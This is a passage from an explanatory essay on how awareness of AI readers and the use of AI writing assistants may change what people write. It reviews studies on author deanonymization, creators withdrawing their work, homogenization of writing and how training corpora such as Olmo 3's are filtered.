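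### Why pseudonyms offer less protection

Many people use a second Reddit account for things they don't want connected to their main one. A model that recognises the main account's author can connect the two, although naming the account behind a comment does not reveal the owner's legal name.

Other methods link an account to a real person. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, turned their posts into descriptions and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, since anyone who links to LinkedIn is not trying hard to hide. Still, work that could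 take a human investigator hours now takes minutes. Karpathy thought old comments were losing their obscurity, and the identities of the people who wrote them are losing it too.

People have few good defences. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future corpora, but it doesn't remove anything from models that already exist. Desai and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to disguise their authors, which gave partial protection. Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying who wrote them fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a separate set of private peer reviews.

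Kaufman recommends asking an AI to rephrase anonymous writing in Piper's style, which would also give Piper an excuse if anyone attributed anonymous posts to her. If many people did this, their posts would stay online but sound more alike. The similarity would come from fear of being identified, but the text would look like any other AI-assisted writing.

All of this evidence is about what models can do. None of these tests followed people who had learned about the risk to see whether they stopped posting, so a chilling effect from author identification is still conjecture. Piper expects anonymity to disappear for people who write a lot, and says she doesn't want anonymous posters to leave. Most people who write anonymously probably don't know that a model can identify them from one text, as Desai and colleagues point out, so they can't react to that risk.

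### What creators do when their work becomes training data

The evidence is better on people who object to training itself. *FicSim* (2025) reports that 96% of authors in a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, opposed the use of their work for AI training without their explicit consent. The survey figure doesn't measure how many would refuse if someone asked or paid them, or how many have written less.

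*Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found a wider range of views in hour-long interviews with 33 North American writers. Many wanted respect, which for professionals usually meant payment, but they also felt powerless. When one novelist told her agent that her books were in a pirated collection used for training, he said he had received the same complaint dozens of times that week. Others struggled to see how their work could matter at such a scale, and one did not want a cheque for 23 cents.

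Some writers were glad to contribute. A novelist who had never used a language model thought influencing how the machine thinks might be "my place in history". Two writers from under-represented racial groups wanted their work included because they thought models needed more diversity. But a Black writer feared that training would blend such work into art without race, which would benefit people already in power. Another writer, who had published throughout their gender transitions, feared people could use a model trained on that work against their community.

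A poet and translator said that, if asked for consent, they would hold some pieces back until they had got the value out of them. A science fiction writer was already posting fewer ideas on social media, but said this was because winning awards had made the ideas seem more valuable. Such caution can look like a reaction to AI even when it has another cause. The interviews help explain writers' reasons, but Gero and colleagues chose participants for variety, so the proportions among them don't apply to writers in general.

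Some writers of fan fiction, who post stories about existing characters for free, have removed their public stories in "data strikes", and others have deliberately written sexually explicit stories to spoil AI training data, according to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026). In 2025 someone copied a huge number of public stories from Archive of Our Own, the best-known fan fiction site, into a dataset. Many authors then locked their stories so that only registered users could read them, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on the fan-run wiki Fanlore that gives no count. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the site, limits how quickly programs can download stories, according to its *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*.

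When fan fiction authors lock a story, other fans can still read it, but ordinary crawlers can't collect it. Publishers who block AI crawlers do the same for whole websites. These restrictions can therefore change a corpus even if people write as much as before.

The best measurement of behaviour comes from photography. In August 2020 the image-sharing site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos that anyone could use to train commercial AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not, before and after the release. Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month.

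Unsplash took 25,000 photos, in no deliberate order, from those that its editors had featured and software had labelled as nature. This makes the comparison more convincing than one between people who volunteered for training and people who refused. The selection still wasn't completely random, because photographers with many suitable pictures were more likely to be included. Following both groups over time removes any constant difference between them, but prolific photographers might have been closer to losing interest in the site.

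Two other findings suggest that the dataset was the cause. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset reduced their uploads almost twice as much as those with one, and the effect grew after the public heard about more capable image generators. The photographers' activity on Instagram didn't change, so they seem to have kept taking pictures but withdrawn from a site that gave their work to AI developers.

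Compared with the pictures already on Unsplash, the remaining uploads also fell in variety by about 5% and in novelty by about 30%. Peukert and colleagues attribute this mostly to a change in who was uploading. Professionals and more successful photographers cut back the most, while individual photographers' new pictures became somewhat less varied but no less novel. This is evidence that when people know their work may be used to train AI, a collection can become more uniform because some of them leave, even if those who stay hardly change their work.

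Writers may not respond as strongly as photographers. A photographer can post the same picture on Instagram instead, but someone who answers a question in a specialist forum may have nowhere else to post the answer. Lin (2024), cited by Peukert and colleagues, found that contributors to the art site DeviantArt published 22% less after it introduced an AI image generator. Both the new competitor and the use of their work may have discouraged them.

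### Who is likely to speak, and who to fall silent?

No study has measured which writers gain or lose a share of the training corpus when some write for models and others stop writing, so any answer for text is conjecture. People who say they write for models tend to have established public identities and ideas they want to spread. Cowen and Goedecke can give an essay away because they value the attention more than the money from selling it. If their advice to write for models becomes popular, models will probably learn more from confident writers who were already well represented.

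Novelists and journalists who earn their living from writing have more reason to withhold their work. If they behaved like the photographers on Unsplash, the public web would lose some of its most skilled work first, although their publishers might still license it to AI companies.

The risk of identification affects a different group and is greatest for people who publish a lot under their own names but also need to say something anonymously, such as an academic reviewing a powerful colleague's paper. Piper expects that companies will soon be able to identify a former employee who posts a detailed review of them. People at risk have no reason to stop signing their ordinary work, but they would stop writing anonymous criticism. A corpus could therefore lose candid accounts of workplaces and professions while barely shrinking.

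People with little public writing are safer from being identified for now, but an exaggerated news story claiming that AI can identify anyone could still lead them to stop posting, even if no model could have named them. In the surveillance research, people's beliefs about being watched mattered even when nobody had punished them.

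## Is the cause the AI reader or the AI writing assistant?

Cover letters can grow more alike for several reasons. Applicants may all be writing what they think will get past a screening program. They may have drafted their letters with the same chatbot, or they may have read so much chatbot prose that they now write like a chatbot even without using one. Writing for the program belongs to the second link of the chain, while drafting with a chatbot and picking up its style belong to the fifth, where models influence writers.

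Finished text rarely shows which of these happened. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had an OpenAI model complete sentences from news articles published in 2020 and 2021, then looked for words it used far more often than the journalists had. The 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common in the news by 2023–2024, on average across the languages, while words that the model and the journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. This trend could come from journalists who used a chatbot or from journalists who had absorbed its vocabulary.

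The same problem affects *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which examined over 37,000 papers on language technology. The papers' style had shifted in the same direction that a language model shifts the passages it edits, and the study attributes many of these shifts to the use of such models. But authors who only imitated model-edited papers would show the same shifts.

### What the "70% change" measures

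Experiments can isolate the effect of AI assistance by giving a chatbot to only some writers. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model.

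GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing for the claim, arguing against it or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. The paper's introduction reports this as a "70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", but the figure is a relative difference between the two groups, not the share of essays that changed sides. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

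Nobody recorded the participants' views on money beforehand, so the trial can't show that any individual gave up a position. Participants also chose how much to use the model. Someone with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Random assignment supports a fair comparison between all 55 people who had access and the 45 who did not, but not one that singles out the heavy users.

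The two groups also received different warnings. The instructions for people without AI said that the researchers would check responses for AI-generated content and would not pay anyone who had used AI. This gave these writers a reason to sound human, perhaps by being more personal or more opinionated, that the writers with the chatbot did not have. The warning may have had little effect, but the groups differed in the scrutiny they expected as well as in the assistance they had.

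Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Essays by lighter users resembled those written without AI.

### Can a model fix the grammar and leave the meaning alone?

Abdulhai and colleagues ran a second test that avoided self-selection. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

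The study measured changes in meaning with software that represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' general revisions moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction, whichever company made the model. Neither an audience effect nor imitation can explain this, because the models all started from the same human drafts.

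The paper reports that AI revisions changed meaning even when the instruction was to revise for grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked to revise the grammar, Anthropic's model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the student's conclusion, which the new reason contradicted.

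However, along with the grammar instruction, the models received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Without the comments, grammar edits changed the meaning about two thirds less on average. On one measure, the change fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for OpenAI's model and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Google's. The paper also reports large changes from "minimal" edits, but the instruction in its appendix was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which does not ask for minimal changes. The test is good evidence that models push essays in a common direction when people ask for a revision, but the risk is much smaller for a writer who asks only for grammar corrections.

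Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one human-written and one AI-generated review, according to a commercial detector. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The paper's abstract calls this difference "a full point", but it is 0.3 points. AI reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, and less likely to comment on clarity. The conference prohibited AI-written reviews and senior colleagues could see who had written each one, so these reviewers had little reason to write for a machine. But more generous reviewers may have been more likely to use AI, which could explain some of the gap in scores.

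### Suggestions and ideas

An assistant can influence even the sentences that people write themselves. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some people had no assistance, and the rest had an autocomplete tool that offered text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed the tool to either praise or criticise social media.

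People with the tool took an average of about 31% of their text from its suggestions. Those with the favourable tool wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. At those odds, a topic that 20% of people would otherwise mention would be mentioned by about 50%. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise the 20% to about 29%.

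These ratios probably overstate the tool's influence. Autocomplete continues the existing text, so a person who has started to write about bullying will see suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The difference between the favourable and critical groups is better evidence, because the original experiment assigned people to a tool regardless of what they planned to say.

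To find out how this happens, the researchers gave 19 more people the same task and interviewed them while replaying their sessions. Writers normally search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. With the tool, many read a suggestion, asked themselves whether they agreed and then added their own experience to support it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions but by arguing against them still wrote about the topics the tool had raised. Participants felt in control because they could delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the tool suggested.

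Each tool narrowed the range of topics among the people who used it, but the two groups of users became less like each other. Assistance therefore makes a population's writing more alike only if people's assistants make similar suggestions. The editing test suggests that commercial models often do, since models from three companies all moved the essays in much the same direction.

### When assistance makes writing more alike

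*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on whether language models reduce variety in people's style, opinions and ways of reasoning. It concludes that the evidence of harm outweighs the evidence that models foster diversity. In one experiment it cites, Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer details specific to Indian culture.

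Much of the other evidence that Sourati and colleagues cite is about text that models generate alone. Such studies show what an assistant is likely to suggest, but a writer may change or ignore the suggestion. They also cite falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing, but this is ambiguous in the same way as the trend in news vocabulary. They suggest that people could start to treat the step-by-step format of model answers as the correct way to think. They have little evidence that this is happening, and they list the lack of long-term studies among the open questions.

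In two experiments reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a sales pitch for a digital camera, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot's full drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories began with "I woke up". Most participants revised the drafts or asked for changes, and their final texts were much more varied than the drafts. But by most measures, these texts were more alike than those of people who had worked alone.

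Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among participants with the chatbot, those offered the originality bonus copied less of its text and produced more varied writing. This difference was clear for the sales pitches but not statistically significant for the stories. Writers' beliefs about what an evaluator wants can therefore partly offset the assistant's effect.

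*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found no homogenization. In supervised computer rooms, 211 undergraduates learned about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and wrote an essay, about half of them with access to AI. A detector attributed 6.6% of the text to AI in the group without access and 22 percentage points more in the group with access. Yet the average similarity between essays, on a scale where 1 is the closest match, was 0.788 in the group without access and differed by only 0.003 in the group with access.

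How the students used the chatbot may explain why their essays did not measurably become more alike. Among those with access, 56% asked it to explain concepts and only 29% asked it to draft text. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, 91% of the story writers with a chatbot and 83% of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft. Contractor and Reyes suggest instead that their open-ended questions left room for different answers, but this explanation seems weaker because short stories are even more open-ended and did become more alike. The students had also all received the same introductory reading on their topic, so their essays may have been too similar from the start for the measure to detect a small change.

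Two smaller studies provide similar evidence. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Their text moved towards the suggestion much more in a task where the AI gave a complete answer than in one where it gave a partial answer. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), by Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, students with unlimited access to a chatbot wrote essays closer to its replies than students who could ask for only three short replies. Each group had eight students, so that result is only suggestive.

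### Do people pick up AI phrasing without using AI?

Morteza Dehghani, one of the review's authors, said in the Axios article *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who don't use language models "start writing more like LLMs". The review says that merely interacting with AI-generated text can affect people, but it cites a source from 2014, long before ChatGPT.

The best measurements come from speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classified as spontaneous. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mixture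 that tracked "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate in science and technology podcasts and 7% less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, but the increase was statistically clear for only 13. "Delve" later fell below its estimated level, a decline also seen in research papers.

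Podcasters may use ChatGPT or may have prepared for an episode with it, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects or actions, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

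Participants gave these descriptions without AI help and weren't told that an AI would be the audience, so the experiment is strong evidence of imitation. But it does not settle Dehghani's claim, because every participant had just talked to a chatbot. Neither the podcast data nor the experiment compares people who use AI with people who don't. Non-users could plausibly learn the words from colleagues or AI-written articles, but the evidence for that is indirect.

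The experiment also measured single words a few minutes later. There is less evidence of a lasting change in prose. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, the students wrote another essay a week later without AI. Those who had used AI before wrote no more like a model than the others did, and their essays were no more similar to one another. One 35-minute session may be too little to change how anyone writes.

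Knowing what AI prose sounds like can also make people avoid it. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI at the Poynter Institute, told Axios that he now tries to avoid em dashes because readers might think AI had written his work. In this case, concern about how human readers will react discourages him from imitating AI prose.

### How one cause can lead to another

The extra pasting in the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues suggests that an AI reader can lead people to use an AI assistant. Job applicants may have a practical reason to use one. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening résumés favour text written by AI. Simple changes to the screening system substantially reduced this bias. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, describes a possible cycle in which AI assistance makes applications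 more alike and evaluators come to prefer those written by models.

If applicants use a chatbot because they expect an AI judge, both the chatbot and the expected judge contribute to the resulting sameness. Comparing only applicants with equal chatbot use would then leave out part of the audience effect, because expecting the judge caused some of that use. Expecting a machine reader can also reduce chatbot use. Several writers in Tabach's experiment gave up the chatbot after the warning about AI detection.

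### An experiment to separate them

To separate the effect of the audience from the effect of AI assistance, researchers would have to assign both at random. They would tell one third of the writers that a person will read their text, one third that an AI will, and one third that nobody will. Half of each third would write with a chatbot and half without. Researchers would then measure the average difference between pairs of texts within each of the six groups. The numbers below are invented, and higher values mean more varied writing.

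| Announced reader | Chatbot blocked | Chatbot allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| A person | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| An AI | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In this example, replacing a human reader with an AI reduces variety by 0.02 when there is no chatbot. Allowing the chatbot reduces it by 0.06 when the reader is a person. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would reduce variety by 0.08, but it falls by 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.28. The extra 0.04 is an interaction, which we would expect if people relied more on the chatbot when writing for an AI.

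The writers would need the same task and the same pay. A flat fee would be fairer than a bonus for quality, which would make no sense to people told that nobody would read their work. Researchers would also have to compare everyone given access to the chatbot, including those who ignored it, to avoid the self-selection that weakens the result on neutral essays. The six groups would probably require at least 600 people in total, and more to detect a small interaction, because Jo and Raghavan found a clear effect of the reward with 100 people per group but not with 50.

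Random assignment would spread people who already imitate AI evenly across the groups, so imitation could not explain a difference between them. But comparing the groups would not show how much imitation there is. If everyone had already picked up the same habits from chatbots, the writing in all six groups would be less varied than it would have been a few years ago. To measure imitation, researchers could first expose some writers to AI prose, much as Yakura and colleagues did with synonyms.

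No published study appears to have run this experiment. Almog and colleagues varied who participants were told would read their work, but not access to outside tools. Abdulhai and colleagues varied assistance but warned only one group about checks for AI text. Jo and Raghavan came closest. They varied assistance together with the reward and measured variety across writers, but did not vary who would read the work. Jo and Raghavan's software already prevents people from switching to other tools and saves the text every five seconds, so this experiment would mostly require new instructions and more participants.

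## Which human writing ends up in training data?

Later models learn from changes in how people write only if the changed text enters a training corpus, and developers discard most of the web pages they collect. *Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account of this selection because the Allen Institute for AI released the model's training data and described how it chose each part.

### From 252.6 billion pages to 3.15 billion

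Most of the model's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008. Its crawler can't log in to websites, so the archive doesn't include private group chats or locked fan fiction stories. The Olmo team took 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to December 2024, and reduced them in stages.

| Step | Pages left | Share of pages removed |
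|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | |
| Simple rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.7 billion | 85% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% (but 14% of the text) |
| Selection by quality and topic | 3.15 billion | 67% |

Length limits alone removed about 40% of the original pages. Exact copies were common because Common Crawl revisits many pages repeatedly. When several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the most recently crawled one. So if an author softens a few lines of an old post, the softened version is more likely to remain. But a post that its author has deleted can still be in the corpus, because an earlier snapshot may contain it.

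In the last step, the team sorted the pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. It dropped the lowest-scoring 40% in each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. To decide how much of each topic to use, it trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would give the best results on tests of question answering, maths and code. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science and software than the web does. The tests did not measure how fairly a mixture represented public opinion.

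About one page in 80 survived the whole process. Much of the removed material was fragments, spam or copies, but only one in three of the 9.7 billion distinct pages remained.

For midtraining, the team chose Reddit forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These made up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens used at that stage. Such questions can preserve what forum users knew, but little of how they expressed it.

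Other developers probably select web pages in a similar way. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely the same, although some are stricter than others.

### The filter is a machine reader too

The program that scores pages for quality is a classifier, which learns from examples which words and phrases distinguish good text from ordinary text. The Olmo team took its good examples from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and from three collections of chatbot conversations or chatbot training examples. It used ordinary web pages for contrast. A page should therefore score well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. AI models wrote many of the answers that the classifier learned from.

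Writers never see these scores, so the classifier gives them no reason to write differently. But it could still amplify changes that people make for other machine readers. The repair shop owner who rewrites a page as questions and short answers for a chatbot also makes it look more like the classifier's good examples. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pages have been rewritten this way. Dropping the lowest-scoring 40 pages would raise their share to 17% if all ten survived, before any pages are repeated, and cut it to zero if none did. No published study appears to have tested which is closer to the truth.

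To test whose writing such filters remove, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, which used Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good writing, and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) notes that the filter's scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize.

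School newspapers make a useful test because the writers are similar in age and are writing the same kind of text. But the GPT-3 filter is old, and a classifier trained on chatbot answers may have different biases.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 more recent filters treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans use. Most of the filters were more likely to keep texts in the mainstream English of white Americans than texts in African American Language, particularly when the texts were social media posts or song lyrics. Across the 12 open corpora the paper examined, the share of documents containing African American Language was as low as 0.007%. Software identified these documents, so the true share may differ somewhat.

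A filter can therefore make a corpus more uniform even if nobody has changed how they write. If a new model has a narrower range of English than an older one, researchers would have to rule out a change of filter before blaming self-censorship.

Developers can build a corpus without a quality classifier. The survey lists several examples, including the first version of Dolma, the corpus behind the Olmo models. But when the Olmo team tested different selections of text on small models, repeating the highest-scoring pages improved results on question answering, maths and code. Developers who compete on such tests therefore have good reason to keep using a classifier.

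### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

Website owners can keep their text out of training data before any filter runs by blocking crawlers in their robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most visited, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

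Some kinds of sites block crawlers more often than others. Only 4% of shopping sites did so, compared with 34% of news outlets. Among outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55% blocked GPTBot, compared with fewer than 4% of those it rates low. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58%) than left-leaning (20%) or right-leaning ones (4%). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap in May 2025, when 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler and only 9.1% of misinformation sites did.

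A 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that robots.txt files restricted about 5% of C4, while websites' terms of service restricted 45%. Comparing these figures with those from 2025 can't show how fast blocking grew, because the 2024 figures are shares of a corpus and the 2025 figures are shares of websites. The audit shows that many owners object in legal language that crawlers don't process. According to studies summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the number of sites naming AI crawlers in robots.txt rose sharply at first and then grew more slowly. A small but growing number of sites invite these crawlers.

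Blocking may already have changed what is in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, another corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They found no decline in educational quality. They don't claim that blocking caused these shifts, and much else changed on the web in those five years.

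Some developers lose more than others. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and refuse other crawlers. An open corpus like Olmo's may therefore lose text that a wealthy company still has.

### How much web text comes from AI?

Estimates of the share of AI-written text range from a tenth to a half, partly because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) used newly published websites saved by the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*,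 by the search marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and lists.

| Study | Text counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
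| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite counts only articles that are primarily AI-generated, while the other three studies include text that a person wrote and AI edited. All four rely on detectors, which make mistakes.

The gap between the 33% and 10% estimates for English pages is the hardest to explain, because the pages were only a month apart and both teams used the same archive and main detector. Visokay and colleagues estimated the detector's error rate using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, then corrected for AI text it had missed. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other standard text first, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These differences would tend to make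 the Visokay estimate higher, but neither study shows how much each one matters.

The two 35% figures are not directly comparable. Dolezal and colleagues counted websites that were new in mid-2025, whereas the Pew figure covers pages published since November 2022 and includes only those that carry a date. Dated pages make up 10% to 15% of the total, according to Pew Research Center's methodology page.

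Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year instead of 4.6. Both can be right, because adding new articles that are half AI-written keeps raising the AI share of all pages, and raises it faster than when AI wrote a smaller part of new articles.

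AI text is most common on small sites that few others link to. In August 2026 it appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% in the most connected. It appeared on 29.5% of pages at .com addresses and about 6% at US government and university addresses. A corpus that draws heavily on prominent institutions would therefore contain less AI text than the web as a whole.

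The share of AI text in a corpus also depends on when the pages were collected. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after the last snapshot that Olmo 3 used. A team collecting the same kind of corpus today would start with more than twice that share.

Dolezal and colleagues also compared the content of the websites. Those with AI text scored 0.70 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for the others. They were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.070 rather than 0.053, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and factual errors or a more uniform style. Sales pages were cheerful before ChatGPT, so the sentiment gap may exist because businesses selling something use AI more than other people do. Either way, a model trained on these pages would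 learn from more cheerful text.

### The conversations that nobody wrote down

Even before ChatGPT, the corpus was an unrepresentative sample of what people think. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer argue that models learn from writing and scripted speech but have little access to unscripted conversation, which makes up most human speech.

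The human communication missing from training data may differ systematically from what is included. People are often harsher online than face to face. When two people argue on social media and then make up over the phone, usually only the argument leaves a permanent record. A model trained on such records may overestimate how quarrelsome people are.

Historians face the same problem with old texts. Schneier and Palmer point out that Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and that his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". By those figures, he used the word about 21 times as often per word written as the other surviving authors combined. Anyone who studied Rome through word counts would overestimate how much ordinary Romans cared about their republic.

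The essay relies on analogies and doesn't measure how the gap affects a model. Some unscripted speech is also available, since podcasters have published hundreds of thousands of such conversations. But podcasters know they have an audience, and few record family quarrels or complaints about their boss.

What people post already differed from what they say in person before they were aware of machine readers. That awareness can widen the gap, as it may have done after the Snowden leaks, but researchers need to measure any distortion of the corpus against the skew that already existed.

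### What developers can correct

Older archives offer the most direct remedy. Text from before ChatGPT contains almost no AI writing, and its authors had no reason to write for chatbots. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) built a whole corpus of 41 billion tokens from 71 collections in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Simple rules cut 1.7 billion entries to 731 million before further filtering.

However, old text can't teach a model about recent events or current opinions. Using it can also go against what site owners now want. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl. Removing this text would respect the owners' wishes but lose good material.

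Developers can regain access to newspapers and other professional writing by buying licences, but small or nonprofit developers may be unable to afford them. Private conversation is harder to buy. Schneier and Palmer mention a startup that pays people to record their phone calls for AI training, but warn that doing this at scale would raise serious privacy concerns. People might also speak more carefully if they know their calls will be used to train AI, so the recordings could show the same audience effect they were meant to correct.

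Reweighting the pages takes less work, because the developer only has to count some more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose adjusting the sampling to compensate for the underrepresentation of the kinds of sites that block crawlers. In the earlier example of 40 critics and 60 supporters of a policy, half the critics stopped posting. Counting each remaining critic's text twice would restore the critics' share to 40%.

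Repeating the remaining critics' text to restore criticism's share of the data works only if the developer knows what that share should be and those critics resemble the ones who left. If the most vulnerable people went silent, doubling the text of bolder critics restores the amount of criticism but not what the others would have said. A model also gains less each time it sees the same text, so the Olmo team capped repetition at seven copies.

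Developers could also choose different examples of good writing for the quality classifier, or use a detector to remove AI text. The Olmo team's rules and classifiers cost only about $11,300 in computing for all 252.6 billion pages, but a good AI detector is itself a language model and needs far more computing per page. Visokay and colleagues skipped one of their two detectors on pages in other languages because it caught too little AI text there to justify the expense. Removing everything a detector flags would also discard some purely human writing, along with posts by people who used AI only to put their own ideas into better English.

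## Does pressure on writers show up in the models trained on their text?

The best-studied case is state control of the media. Governments have long told writers what to publish and punished them for publishing other things, and language models now learn from the resulting text. Research on these models tests the fourth link of the chain, from changed text to a changed model. The pressure in this case comes from officials, so the results apply to pressure from machine readers only by analogy.

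### Two Chinese encyclopedias

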